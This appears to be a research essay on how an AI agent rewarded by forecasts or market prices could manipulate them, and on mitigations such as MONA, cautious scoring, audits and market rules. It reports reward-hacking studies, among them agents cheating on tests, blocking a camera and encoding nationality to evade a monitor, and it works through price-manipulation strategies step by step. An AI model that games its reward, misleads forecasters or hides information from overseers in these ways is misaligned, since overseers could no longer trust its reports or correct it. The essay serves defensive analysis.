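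The city must also adopt whichever plan the draw selects. When the draw selects the worse plan, the city will be tempted to adopt the better one anyway, and traders who expect this again have an incentive to manipulate the forecasts. Chen and colleagues concede that hiring a slower developer on purpose is "simply not credible behavior" for a manager. Hudson adds that when the forecaster is an AI system in training, giving a plan a very small chance of being drawn requires a very large amount of training data.

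Even if the city carries out the remedy correctly, randomisation does not remove outside incentives, which Chen and colleagues leave out of their model. Suppose the agent's reward is $10,000 times the price of plan B, payable only if the city adopts it. By pushing plan A down to 49 cents, the agent raises its chance of being paid from 10% to 90%. With plan B at 50 cents, that increase is worth $4,000 on average, and the push costs $243. Randomisation means the agent has to pay for manipulation, as it would in an ordinary prediction market, but the gain may still far exceed the cost.

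### Do people take advantage of refunds?

In *Manipulation in Conditional Decision Markets*, Teschner, Rothschild and Gimpel (2017) tested this on workers from Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Each participant traded on two urns of 100 balls and knew whether each held 32 or 68 black balls. Each urn had a market, with a logarithmic market maker, on whether a ball drawn from it would be black. A computer then chose an urn, drew a ball from it, settled that urn's market and cancelled the other. The right choice was the urn with more black balls.

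Participants played eight rounds for pay that depended on their trading and averaged about $2.50. The researchers made manipulation easy to spot. They excluded nearly half the recruits for failing a test on the rules and displayed the expected payout from each market on screen. They also set the opening prices so that in about half the cases a participant could earn more by steering the computer to the worse urn. On average, manipulation paid about five times as much as honest trading.

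In the first experiment, each participant traded alone, under one of four rules for choosing the urn.

| How the computer chose | Participants | Higher price was on the wrong urn | Computer chose the wrong urn |
|---|---|---|---|
| It drew from both urns | 67 | 17.4% | |
| At random, ignoring prices | 85 | 18.9% | 50.0% |
| At random, favouring the higher price | 134 | 21.5% | 40.2% |
| Always the higher price | 112 | 21.8% | 21.8% |

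When manipulation was profitable, the combined pricing error in the two markets was nearly 6 points larger under the two rules that used prices than when the computer drew from both urns. There was no significant difference when manipulation was unprofitable. Some participants therefore manipulated prices, but most of the wrong prices had other causes, since prices favoured the wrong urn 17.4% of the time even when nobody could affect a decision.

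Adding randomness didn't reduce manipulation, and it nearly doubled the share of wrong choices. Teschner and colleagues conclude that a decision-maker does better by following the prices. But they don't describe multiplying the payouts by 1/d, so they probably tested only half of Chen and colleagues' remedy. Without the larger payouts, participants can still cheaply push down the price of an urn that the computer will probably reject.

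In the second experiment, participants traded in pairs. The researchers compared 94 people whose computer always chose the higher-priced urn to 92 whose computer ignored prices. When manipulation was profitable, the pricing error was 0.6 points smaller in the group that could influence the decision. Teschner and colleagues take this as strong evidence that a second trader eliminates manipulation. But the standard error was 5 points, so the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from 10 points smaller to 9 points larger. The same comparison in the first experiment gave a difference of about 8 points, which the second experiment was too small to rule out.

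Habit may be part of the explanation. Teschner and colleagues say that most investors are used to pushing prices towards what they believe. The researchers also say they felt tempted to trade honestly in their own trial runs, even though manipulation was more profitable. An agent trained on its reward would have less reason to keep this habit. The participants also had no outside incentive, whereas the bridge agent would have one.

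### Attacks on crypto projects

Some cryptocurrency projects use decision markets to control real money. Hanson proposed this form of governance and calls it futarchy. MetaDAO, which launched on the Solana blockchain in November 2023 according to Blockworks' *MetaDAO is making markets into its government*, runs such markets for itself and other projects. Each proposal has a pass market and a fail market, in which people trade the project's token. Trades in the pass market take effect only if the proposal passes, and trades in the fail market only if it fails. The proposal passes if the token's average price over the trading period is higher in the pass market.

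On 31 July 2026 someone proposed that Umbra, a privacy project governed by these markets, transfer $1.57 million, almost everything it had, to the proposer's wallet. Blockworks' *The Market Said No* describes how the attacker raised the pass price with a series of small purchases, then sold $103,600 of tokens in the fail market, which drove the price there down to 26 cents. Like the bridge agent's bets against plan A, this sale would have been void if the proposal had passed.

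Other traders responded by selling in the pass market, where the token was overpriced, and buying in the fail market, where it was cheap. An $86,000 sale and then 67 trades in eight minutes pushed the pass price back below the fail price. The attacker soon gave up after committing about $135,000, and the proposal failed with the pass price 17% below the fail price. Because the proposal failed, the attacker's sale in the fail market took effect, and traders who had bought the cheap tokens kept them.

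A month earlier, an attacker had taken more than $21 million from the cryptocurrency project BONK, which made decisions by ordinary vote. Protos' *Single address votes 99.9% to drain BONK treasury of $21M* reports that only six others voted. The comparison suggests that the chance of a profit brings out opponents who wouldn't bother to vote. But anyone could see that giving away Umbra's treasury would make the token less valuable, and few people could tell as easily which of two plans was better.

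In Solana Compass' *The Rise of MetaDAO*, MetaDAO's co-founder describes an earlier failed attempt. A trader named Ben Hawkins proposed to buy $50,000 of MetaDAO's tokens below the market price and spent $250,000 trying to get the proposal through, much of it in the pass market. Others sold to him at his inflated prices, and the proposal failed, so his purchases in the pass market would not have taken effect. The co-founder has an interest in presenting this as a success for the system.

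*Futarchy is insecure without a trusted gatekeeper*, a post on an Ethereum research forum, argues that less blatant proposals are harder to stop. In one example, a consultant asks for $1 million for work that a project doesn't need. The token is worth $1 if the proposal fails and 98 cents if it passes, but the project's rules require the pass price to stay at $1.02 for approval. The consultant overpays by 4 cents for each token that other traders sell. If those traders sell 10 million tokens, the consultant spends $400,000 to gain $1 million. The traders would have to sell 25 million to make the attempt unprofitable, and if the proposal fails, the consultant loses only the cost of submitting it.

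A commenter on the post doubts that this would happen often in practice. He or she expects traders to sell more aggressively, because a project that approves one such payment will probably approve others. If a payment cost a project 1 or 2% of its value, the commenter would value its token 5 to 10% lower. This reasoning wouldn't protect the bridges, because a contract on plan B pays according to whether a bridge fails, regardless of what the decision implies about later decisions.

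### Honest prices that still mislead

Refunds can distort a decision even if everyone trades honestly. The same post describes a $600,000 marketing campaign that would be worth $1.2 million to a project if a major exchange takes part and $100,000 if it doesn't. The exchange has a 20% chance of agreeing, so the campaign would lose $280,000 on average. But traders know that their bets in the pass market count only if the proposal passes, which is more likely if the exchange agrees. They therefore price the token as though agreement were more likely than it is. Because the decision depends on an average of prices over time, this early optimism can carry the proposal through even if the exchange later declines. The post adds that the effect is self-limiting, since traders will allow for the bad campaigns that pass.

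The bridge agent could exploit this by proposing a plan that works only if the riverbed is sound, shortly before the results of an underwater survey come out. Traders who expect the city to reject the plan after a bad survey would price it as though the survey will probably be good. The agent wouldn't have to place a bet or hide anything.

The post suggests that in most cases, chosen at random, the project should base its decision on the market prices and cancel all the bets. In the rest, it would settle the bets but decide at random whether to carry out the proposal. Bets would then count only when prices had no influence on the decision, so traders would have to estimate what the proposal would cause. As with Chen and colleagues' remedy, the project would sometimes have to carry out a proposal despite unfavorable prices.

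## Would AI traders correct a manipulated price or manipulate it themselves?

In experiments, AI traders have usually corrected a wrong price when the right one was easy to work out, but often failed when the right price depended on what other traders knew. They also tend to make the same mistakes, so a manipulator faces fewer independent opponents. Simpler trading programs have learned by trial and error to manipulate simulated markets, but nobody appears to have published an experiment that rewards language-model traders based on the price itself.

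### Three AI traders with different clues

A market corrects itself only if its traders can work out what others know by watching them trade. *Information Aggregation with AI Agents* (Galanis, 2026) tested whether language models can do this. In each market, three AI traders bet on a yes-or-no question, such as whether a company's profits would pass a target. The answer depended on three facts, each equally likely to be true or false, and no trader knew all three. The traders had £1,000 each and took turns trading with a logarithmic market maker for three, six or nine rounds. Galanis ran 1,772 of these markets in January 2026, using eight models in twelve teams.

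The last column of the table shows the probability that the median market gave to the right answer.

| Level | Facts each trader knew | The answer is yes if | Actual facts | Probability of the right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | One | At least two are true | All true | Almost 1 |
| Medium | One | All three are true | Two true, one false | Almost 1 |
| Hard | One | All three are true | All true | 0.73 |
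| Very hard | Two | Exactly two are true | All true | 0.50 |

At the easy level, the first trader knows that one fact is true. There is a 75% chance that at least one of the others is too, so the trader should move the price to 0.75. The second trader can tell from this price that the first trader's fact is true. The second trader's own fact is also true, so the answer must be yes.

The very hard level requires a longer chain of reasoning. The first trader knows that facts B and C are true, so the answer depends on fact A, and the right price is 0.5. The others can infer that B and C are not both false, because if they were, the first trader would have moved the price to 0. The second trader knows A and C and also leaves the price at 0.5. If C had been false, the second trader would have known that B was true, and therefore known the answer. The third trader, who knows A and B, can conclude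 from the unchanged price that C is true as well, which makes the answer no.

In theory, perfectly rational traders would find the answer at every level. But at the hardest level, the median AI market did no better than a coin toss, and 30% of markets ended within 0.1 of the wrong answer. People also do badly on puzzles like this, and rarely manage more than two steps of the reasoning they require.

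Traders who see the price of the bridge contract rise face a similar problem, because they have to work out what the buyer knows.

### Starting prices that carried no information

In the part of the experiment closest to manipulation, Galanis set the opening price at 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7. A trader who reasons correctly will ignore this price because it contains no information about the answer. Traders could afford to correct it, since moving the price from 0.3 to 0.7 cost only about £85.

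The opening price made no detectable difference to the market's average final error. However, Galanis calculates that the experiment was too small to detect one, because a few very inaccurate markets made the average very noisy. The median error is more reliable, and it didn't depend on the opening price either.

At the hardest level, the opening price did affect the markets with the largest errors. Surprisingly, those errors were larger when the market opened at 0.3, the opening price closest to the correct answer of no. A manipulator needs the final price to move in the direction they push it, so this result suggests that the traders were confused rather than that a manipulated price would persist.

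An arbitrary opening price is also easier to dismiss than a purchase like those in the Manifold experiment, because no trader chose it and it therefore couldn't reflect inside knowledge.

### Withheld and misleading messages

In half of the markets, traders could post public comments. An AI judge classified each comment by whether it revealed the trader's private information, withheld it or stated the opposite. Traders withheld or misstated their information more often at the three harder levels than at the easy one, although nobody had told them to mislead. Allowing comments did not change how accurate the final prices were.

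Galanis instructed some traders to maximise their profit over all their remaining turns and to consider how a trade would affect others' beliefs. This had no clear effect on their honesty. In another 1,728 markets, the traders first read a summary of the earlier results, including the finding that comments didn't affect accuracy. Their comments became less honest, but the prices did not improve.

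The traders didn't seem to be following a plan. A trader loses nothing by revealing information once it has made its last trade, but the first two traders were no more open on their last turns in the longest markets. Comments were most honest in rounds 3, 6 and 9, even when the traders knew that the market would last nine rounds. Those were the third trader's turns, and also the three rounds in which a market could end. A manipulator that can't plan ahead may waste its money by trading too early, unless repeated training has taught it when to trade.

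### Stronger models

In April 2026 Galanis ran 576 more markets with GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which were then among the most capable models. The table shows how many markets ended within 0.1 of the right answer.

| Level | Four most capable teams, January | Stronger models, April |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 66.0% | 80.6% |
| Medium | 86.8% | 100% |
| Hard | 43.8% | 51.4% |
| Very hard | 22.2% | 16.7% |

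At the very hard level, the stronger models were usually undecided. Two-thirds of their markets ended near 0.5, and only about 10% ended close to the wrong answer, compared with 30% for all the January teams. Traders this cautious might well pull a manipulated price back towards their own estimate. But they would do the same to a price that someone had moved for a good reason, so the city would lose real information about its bridges. Models have improved since April, and newer ones may solve the hardest level.

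### When a good reader of prices is easier to fool

None of Galanis's traders earned anything from the price itself, so the experiment tests whether traders correct a price, not whether they manipulate it. A small change to the hard level shows what manipulation could look like. Suppose the first trader's fact is true and the price is 0.25. The second trader's fact is false, so they know the answer is no. An honest second trader would sell until the price was close to 0 and earn about £29.

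A second trader with a stake in a high final price could instead buy until the price reached 0.5, as if its fact were true. It would certainly lose £41 on this trade. But if the third trader's fact is true, which happens half the time, the third trader will conclude that all three facts are true and raise the price to 1. Including the profit it would have made by trading honestly, the second trader gives up about £69 for an even chance of moving the final price from 0 to 1. This is worth doing, on average, if that move earns it more than about £139.

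A third trader who couldn't interpret earlier prices would be harder to fool and would move the price back to 0.25. Traders who are better at reading prices could therefore be easier to manipulate, unless they know who has an outside incentive.

### Many traders with the same opinion

AI traders can correct prices when they know what a contract is worth. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) simulated a market in which language models traded alongside traders who bought and sold at random. The price followed fair value more closely as models replaced the random traders. Agreement among the models sped up the correction when their shared information was accurate.

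If their shared belief is wrong, adding more of them doesn't help much. Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, had ten copies of a small 2024 model, Llama 3.1 8B, bet on which of two answers to a question was correct. The correlation between the errors of any two copies, ρ, was about 0.70. A standard formula converts this into an equivalent number of independent forecasters:

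N_eff = N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ)

Ten traders that are copies of one model are equivalent to about 1.4 independent traders, and so are a thousand. The market chose the right answer 67.6% of the time, compared with 70.2% for a single copy working alone. Mixing different companies' models reduced the correlation to about 0.40, which makes ten traders equivalent to 2.2 independent ones.

Much of the correlation came from training the models on people's preferences between answers. In one comparison using a model with 70 billion parameters, this training raised the correlation from 0.47 to 0.75, although the model also became more accurate. The questions were about popular misconceptions, on which models that learned from similar text are especially likely to agree, so the correlation may be lower on other subjects. Still, a bridge market with hundreds of AI traders could be easy to mislead if most of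 them ran on the same model and trusted the same planted article.

AI traders also need money to correct prices. *Beyond Forecasting* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026) describes a test in which six leading models each traded with $10,000 on Kalshi for 57 days. Each lost between 16% and 31% of its money. A trader that keeps losing will have little left to trade against a manipulator.

Wang and colleagues also replayed 58 bets using forecasts and prices their own trading system had recorded on Polymarket. Staking $10 on each lost 10.7% of the money. Staking more where the forecast differed most from the market price lost 55.5%, which suggests that the biggest disagreements were often the forecaster's mistakes. Rules that rejected riskier bets and limited the stakes turned the loss into a 15.9% gain. The sample is small, but it shows why a sensible AI trader might hesitate to bet heavily against a price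 that looks badly wrong, and a manipulator would benefit from that caution.

### Trading programs that learn to manipulate

Most of the evidence on whether AI traders manipulate prices comes from programs that learn to trade by reinforcement learning. Shearer and Rauterberg (2022), in *Learning to Manipulate a Financial Benchmark*, simulated a market whose trades determined a benchmark, a reference price used to calculate what is owed under other contracts. One trader held contracts tied to the benchmark, which gave it an incentive from outside the market to move the benchmark. The others had no such contracts and followed simple fixed strategies.

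The researchers tried both simple manipulation strategies and strategies learned through reinforcement learning. Manipulation reduced the manipulator's gains from trading but significantly increased its gains from contracts tied to the benchmark. Anyone outside the market who held the opposite side of those contracts would have lost. The bridge agent's incentive has the same structure, with the forecast-based reward in place of the contracts. But the other traders couldn't learn to anticipate the manipulator, so the simulation is weak evidence of how well more alert traders would resist.

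Later work found that programs can learn to manipulate even when their only goal is trading profit. *The Agentic Regulator* (2025) describes a simulation in which a program learned spoofing, the placing of orders meant to be cancelled so that other traders misjudge supply or demand. *Can Algorithms Learn to Manipulate the Order Book in Electronic Markets?* (Cartea, 2023) derives the conditions under which a program will learn to spoof and finds that trading conditions on the Nasdaq stock exchange favour it.

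A program can also fail to find a profitable strategy. *Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?* (Tsaknaki, Macrì and Lillo, 2026) simulated a market in which a trader could profit by moving the price with its own trades. The learning program found such strategies when prices were moderately volatile. When volatility was high, neither the program nor the alternative method tested could find them, presumably because random price movements hid the effect of the program's own trades.

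The bridge agent has an easier lesson to learn, because it only has to discover that the price rises when it buys, rather than find a sequence of trades that makes a profit overall. In a quiet market with an automated market maker, it would see the price rise with every purchase.

### Collusion and imitation

Traders who could correct a price may also choose not to compete. According to Galanis, AI traders using reinforcement learning colluded in simulations by Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), making the market less competitive and less efficient.

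When ten informed traders compete in Kyle's model, the price leaves 1/11 of the variance in the contract's value unexplained, or about 9%. If they acted as a single trader, the price would leave half of it unexplained, and their combined expected profit would rise from 0.29 to 0.5 (with σ_u and σ_v both equal to 1). Hanson and Oprea's argument that manipulators attract opponents is therefore weaker if those opponents collude, because the extra profit from trading against a manipulator would do less to improve the price.

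AI systems may also copy a manipulator. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave coding agents programming problems in which one of the tests was wrong. An agent could pass that test only by breaking an explicit rule against cheating. Only 7% of agents cheated when they worked alone. In teams that shared a record of submissions, 94% of agents cheated after seeing that a teammate's cheat had been accepted, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

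Catching the cheat only partly solved the problem. When an AI reviewer rejected almost all cheats but left them in the record, 34% of the agents who saw them still cheated. A warning from an honest agent worked much better before the system accepted a cheat than afterwards. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

Most of these experiments used one OpenAI model, and the others showed that the problem isn't universal. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw a cheat accepted. But a Google DeepMind simulation supports the general finding. Import AI (2026), a newsletter, reports that one of 100 agents found a flaw in the program that graded their work. The exploit spread through the group within 27 minutes, and the agents used it to "solve" their 34 remaining problems.

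If several cities used AI agents to plan maintenance, and those agents shared notes on which plans had earned high rewards, one agent's successful price manipulation could spread in the same way. Agents might also manipulate prices without an example to follow. Telling agents working alone that the system would accept any code that passed the visible tests raised cheating to 30 of 68 agents, compared with 4 of 68 team agents who had an empty record and weren't told this. A city gives its agent similar information when it says the agent's reward will depend on the noon price.

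Traders in a market can profit by betting against a manipulator, a motive that Vaid's agents lacked. Nobody has tested whether this motive is strong enough to stop traders from manipulating the price too.

### The experiment nobody has run

Begin and colleagues come closest to testing an attack by language models. They told some of their traders to work out the right answer and bet against it. With eight such traders out of ten, the market was right 58.8% of the time, compared with 67.6% when all ten were honest. Accuracy rose to 77.2% when a program cancelled the attackers' bets whenever the right answer's price was already above 65 cents. The researchers imposed this rule, although they describe it as attackers deterring themselves. An agent rewarded on the price could still gain by trading when the price was above 65 cents.

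The attackers were also following instructions and earned nothing extra for moving the price. The same problem limits *Your Agent Says Yes* (2026), which assigned AI agents roles in a simulated scheme to promote an asset and then sell it. Testing models on historical data doesn't solve this problem either. *PredictionMarketBench* (Arora and Malpani, 2026) replays recorded orders and trades from Kalshi, so the other traders can't respond to the AI.

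Researchers could run the missing test in Galanis's markets by making the second trader's pay rise with the final price. The third trader would then have a chance to correct the price, and researchers could compare what happens when it knows about the payment and when it doesn't.

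## Which changes to the reward or the forecaster reduce manipulation?

No single change blocks all three ways of raising a forecast. Training an agent one step at a time removes its reason to prepare a later manipulation, but it can still mislead the forecaster in a single report. Independent evidence and cautious scoring reduce the reward for misleading reports and misjudged plans, while trading rules protect only market prices. Rewarding the agent for real outcomes could discourage all three, but outcomes that take ten years arrive too late to train it. Researchers have tested one-step training and cautious scoring on AI systems, but the case for rewarding real outcomes or changing trading rules still rests mostly on calculation.

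### Training the agent one step at a time

Some manipulations take preparation. Suppose the agent asks the city in March to move a strain gauge away from a cracked girder, and submits its maintenance plan in June. The overseer sees no reason for the move and takes 1 point off the agent's score. But without readings from the cracked girder, the June forecast is 3 points higher. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits the March request with both effects, so the agent gains a net 2 points and learns to repeat the request.

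In *MONA* (2025), Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind cut this link. Under their method, each action earns only

immediate reward + approval

where approval is the overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later. (MONA stands for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval.) The March request now loses 1 point, and nothing that happens in June counts towards it. The agent can still carry out long plans, but only through steps whose value the overseer can foresee.

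The researchers compared MONA with ordinary training in three settings. The two methods used the same feedback and differed only in whether later rewards counted towards earlier actions. In the first setting, a language model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. It was rewarded for correct tests, even if they covered very little of the problem. After about 500 training steps, the ordinarily trained agent was repeating one trivial test ten times. When the problem was to sort a list, it tested only a list that was already in order, and its code returned the list unchanged. The MONA agent scored lower on its own tests but higher on tests the researchers had kept back.

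In the second setting, the model summarised a loan application and then accepted or rejected it using only the summary. The researchers built the data so that nationality predicted the right answer every time and cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. With 1 point for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, an agent that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality in the summary. The ordinary agent averaged more than 0.4 without alerting the monitor, because it had learned to describe English applicants less favourably than Welsh ones with the same finances. The MONA agent averaged about 0.4, and changing an applicant's nationality did not affect its decisions.

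In the third setting, the agent was meant to push one box into a hole on a simple grid. A camera ended the game when it detected a box going in, so an agent that first blocked the camera could score twice. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, reports from the original data that the ordinarily trained agent blocked the camera and scored twice in 91.5% of games, while the MONA agent never did and behaved as intended in 99.9%.

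### What one-step training leaves open

MONA doesn't discourage manipulation that takes only one step. Farquhar and colleagues prove that the agent keeps an incentive to influence the approval of its current action, for example by making a human rater expect good results. In *MONA*, a blog post about the research, Farquhar, Lindner and Shah report that the programming agent sometimes wrote code that recognised each test and returned the expected answer. If the bridge agent submits its plan and its report together, it needs only a single step to leave out the cracked girder or to choose a plan that the forecaster overrates.

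Whether MONA discourages trading depends on when the city reads the price. If the city scores every action by the price immediately afterwards, buying contracts raises the agent's reward at once. If the city scores the plan before the agent buys contracts, and gives no approval for the purchase, the agent gains nothing by buying.

MONA also has the drawback that Christiano conceded, because the agent can't learn a strategy that the overseer doesn't understand, even one as good as move 37 in AlphaGo's second Go game against Lee Sedol. The researchers therefore did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, whose reward hacking people could still mostly detect.

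The overseer in the grid experiment had perfect foresight, too. When Heath replaced it with a learned model, the best agent still never exploited the camera, but it behaved as intended in only 11.9% of games. Heath trained for at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, so the agent may not have trained long enough to learn either behavior.

### Could a prediction market be the overseer?

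Farquhar and colleagues suggest that an overseer who can't judge an action could open a prediction market on it or commission a research team. But they note that in the loan example, traders might notice the nationality hidden in a summary and correctly predict that the agent will score well. The overseer would then see a high price and approve the summary without knowing why the price was high.

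A reader of the blog post objected to markets on similar grounds. Traders may guess that a plan will lead to whatever counts as a good outcome even though no single person understands how, which would bring back the problem MONA was meant to solve. One of the authors agreed that, with a market as the overseer, we can no longer say that individual humans understand the agent's strategy.

A contract on whether a bridge will fall down is therefore better for the city than one on whether an inspector will record a failure, because the second gives traders a reason to reward plans that keep failures off the record. Even with the better contract, somebody still has to decide what counts as falling down.

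### Evidence the agent doesn't control

An independent inspection weakens the incentive to mislead the forecaster, because the forecaster can rely less on the agent's report. The signal-jamming model gives a rough estimate of the effect. Suppose the city adds an inspection that is as accurate as the agent's report and that the agent can't game. The best forecast then gives the report and the inspection a weight of 0.44 each, down from 0.8 for the report alone. The results below assume the same costs as before.

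| | Report only | Report and inspection |
|---|---|---|
| Real effort | 0.80 | 0.89 |
| Gaming | 1.60 | 0.89 |
| Forecast error if a new trick halves the cost of gaming | 1.28 | 0.40 |

Gaming falls by almost half, and effort rises because real repairs improve both signals. Making the agent's own instruments more accurate worked less well, because it increased gaming as well as effort.

The city has to pay for the inspections, and they help only if the agent can't influence where the inspectors look. They also do little about misjudged plans if the inspectors have the same blind spots as the forecaster. Inspecting the riverbed would help far more than checking the paint again. Public inspection results could also help traders correct a manipulated price, much as prices on Manifold recovered faster when another site had a forecast on the same question.

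If no independent evidence is available, the forecaster can deliberately give less weight to the agent's report. *Improving Information from Manipulable Data* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019) shows that a decision-maker can become more accurate by committing to underuse data that people manipulate. People manipulate the data more when it gets more weight, and this makes the data less informative when some people manipulate it more than others.

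In the earlier example with agents of varying gaming ability, a forecaster who always made the best use of the report gave it a weight of 0.59. A forecaster who could commit to a weight in advance would choose 0.52. This lowers the average squared error by only about 4%, from 0.326 to 0.312, and also reduces the agent's real effort from 0.59 to 0.52. The commitment is hard to keep, because once the agent has submitted its report, the forecaster could predict better by raising the weight to 0.63. An agent that expects this will go back to gaming more.

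### Several forecasts and a penalty for doubt

An agent that looks for plans the forecaster overrates will have more difficulty if it must find plans that several forecasters overrate. The city could average their forecasts, take the lowest, or subtract something when they disagree. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that all three approaches come from one formula:

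cautious score = −β ln(average of e^(−r/β))

Here r is each forecaster's score and β sets how much disagreement matters. The formula gives the ordinary average of the scores when β is very large and the lowest score when β is close to zero. In between, it gives roughly the average minus the variance of the scores divided by 2β.

Suppose three forecasters all give plan A a 94% chance, while plan B gets 99%, 99% and 87%. Plan B has the higher average, 95%. With β set at 10 percentage points, plan B's cautious score is 93.3 and plan A's is still 94, so the agent scores higher by proposing plan A. The adjustment fails if the forecasters make the same mistake. If three copies of one model have all read the same planted article, their forecasts will be nearly identical and the penalty will be close to zero.

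A single forecaster can also lower its estimates for anything unfamiliar. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, tested this on a program that generates many answers to a question and picks the one that a scoring model rates highest. They trained a small network to predict the scoring model's internal response to typical answers. When the network predicts badly, the answer is probably unlike those the scoring model can score reliably, so the program lowers the answer's score. The table shows how often the program picked a correct answer from 512 candidates.

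| How the program chose | School maths | Harder maths | Varied reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest score | 71.5% | 8.5% | 1.7% |
| Highest score after the penalty | 81.1% | 10.1% | 11.0% |
| Most familiar answer, ignoring the score | 80.3% | 11.9% | 22.1% |

Without the penalty, the program's accuracy on school maths peaked at 79.3% and then fell as the number of candidates grew. The penalty prevented most of this decline. But on the other two tasks the program did better when it ignored the score, which suggests that a small penalty can't make up for a very poor forecaster. The answers came from a small 2024 model that was not trained on the penalised scores. An agent trained on those scores could learn to make bad plans look familiar.

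Some bad plans resemble past ones. In the earlier example, a tenth of past plans neglected the foundations, so another plan that did so would look ordinary and avoid the penalty.

Results from training are mixed. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) reduces the reward when either the learned model or people's preferences are uncertain, and reports 93.6% fewer reward-hacking incidents in simple grid worlds. *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) trained reasoning models first on a fixed set of data and then by trial and error. Keeping them closer to their original behaviour in the first stage led to more reward hacking in the second, although developers often assume that it makes the second stage safer.

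### Withholding part of the reward

The city could pay part of the reward at once and the rest when it knows the outcome. Suppose an honest plan has a forecast of 93% and a true chance of 93%, while a plan that neglects the foundations has a forecast of 95% and a true chance of 75%. The city withholds a share h of the reward and pays it after T years if no bridge has failed. As a fraction of the full reward, the agent's gain from neglecting the foundations is

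(1 − h) × 0.02 − h × γ^T × 0.18

where γ is the agent's discount factor. Without any delay, withholding just over 10% would make the bad plan unprofitable, because the agent would risk losing 18 points of true probability to gain 2 points of forecast. The table shows how the required share grows with the delay.

| Years until the outcome | Share to withhold, γ = 0.95 | Share to withhold, γ = 0.80 |
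|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% |
| 10 | 16% | 51% |
| 40 | 46% | 99.9% |

Withholding 99.9% of the reward leaves almost none of the immediate reward that the forecast was supposed to provide. If training ends this year, a reward due in ten years has no effect on what the agent learns, which is equivalent to γ = 0. In that case, withholding anything less than the whole reward is not enough.

Withholding also fails against a manipulation that leaves the outcome unchanged. If the agent hides the readings from a cracked girder, the bridge is no more likely to fall than before. The agent gains (1 − h) × 0.02 whatever the delay. To remove this gain, the later payment has to depend on the forecast as well as on the outcome. The city could pay the forecast p now and settle the difference later:

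p + γ^T × S × (outcome − p)

The outcome is 1 if every bridge survives and 0 otherwise. If S = 1/γ^T, on average the forecast cancels out and the agent earns the true probability. It can't gain by misleading the forecaster, choosing an overrated plan or pushing up the price, though it could still lose money on its trades. The reward paid on the forecast is then an advance on a payment for results. With γ = 0.95 and a ten-year delay, S is 1.67, and an agent whose forecast was 95% would owe about 1.6 times the full reward if a bridge failed. Somebody would have to guarantee that debt, and the city would still have to wait ten years before the settlement could correct the agent's training.

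The city could shorten the wait by settling up after one year, based on an independent inspection. The inspection would catch hidden cracks, but the agent could still gain from damage that takes longer to appear. The chief executives who cut research when their shares vested illustrate the risk that an agent will time its manipulation to the date when it stops bearing the consequences.

Rewarding an agent for outcomes can also bring back the multi-step manipulation that MONA prevents. Farquhar and colleagues tried basing approval on what happened next in the loan task. A separate, fixed copy of the model read each summary and decided on the loan, and the agent's approval depended on that decision. The agent again learned to hint at nationality through the tone of its summaries, and the fixed model responded to the hints. The researchers therefore insist that approval should depend on how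 good a plan looks beforehand. Simulated hindsight instead shows raters what happens afterward, which protects customers from attractive lies. A city that combined the two methods would have to decide which kind of manipulation it was more worried about.

### Checking a random sample

Auditing a few plans costs less than following up all of them. Suppose each point on the forecast is worth $100 to the agent, so a manipulation that adds two points earns it $200. The city investigates 5% of plans, and its engineers detect 80% of manipulations. A fine of more than

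$200/(0.05 × 0.8) = $5,000

makes manipulation unprofitable on average. This works against misleading reports and, if the engineers examine the right things, against plans that exploit the forecaster's blind spots. It also gives the training algorithm a signal within weeks, at the price of about 500 investigations over 10,000 trials.

If the auditors only wait to see whether a bridge fails, the fine has to be much larger. An honest plan leads to a bridge failure 7% of the time, and a plan that neglects the foundations does so 25% of the time. With γ = 0.95 and a ten-year delay, the fine would have to be about $37,000, and the city would sometimes impose it on an agent that had done nothing wrong.

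Small manipulations are also hard to detect from outcomes. If plans with a 95% forecast actually succeed 93% of the time, the city would need about 1,000 outcomes to have an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference. If they succeed 75% of the time, it would need only about 20. An agent that adds two percentage points to every forecast without doing any damage could therefore go unnoticed for decades.

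### Changing the rules of the market

The simplest protection for a market price is to bar the agent from trading. Suppose the agent's reward is $10,000 times the price, and the market maker has a liquidity of b = $10,000. The agent's most profitable trade would raise the price from 93 to 96.4 cents, for an average net gain of about $209. If the city cancels the whole reward when it catches the agent trading, a 3% chance of getting caught more than removes the expected profit.

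The city would have to extend the ban to anyone who trades on the agent's behalf or profits from its plan, such as a contractor who will do the repairs. Even without paying anyone, the agent could send messages that persuade others to buy. It could also still mislead traders through its report. The ban would also prevent an honest agent that discovers a crack from revealing it by selling, so the city would need another way to get that information, such as direct access to the sensors.

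Subsidizing liquidity makes it more expensive for all traders to push the price, including those the city hasn't identified. To reduce the agent's best push from 3.4 cents to 0.1, the city would have to raise b to about $650,000. It could then lose up to $451,000 on a market that opened at 50 cents. The subsidy would also raise the average profit from correcting a price from 95 to 93 cents, from $38 to about $2,450, which might pay for an inspection.

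But with the subsidy, informed traders would need much more money to move the price. A trader who found a crack and wanted to lower the price from 93 to 80 cents would have to risk $98,000 instead of $1,500. If the market attracts only a few small traders, the subsidy may make it slower to respond to bad news.

Averaging the price over time can have a similar effect without a subsidy. Suppose other traders push the price back to 93 cents every day, and the city pays the agent based on a 30-day average. The agent has to buy again each day, so a given distortion costs it 30 times as much. Its best push falls from 3.4 cents to about 0.2 cents, the same as if the city had multiplied b by 30.

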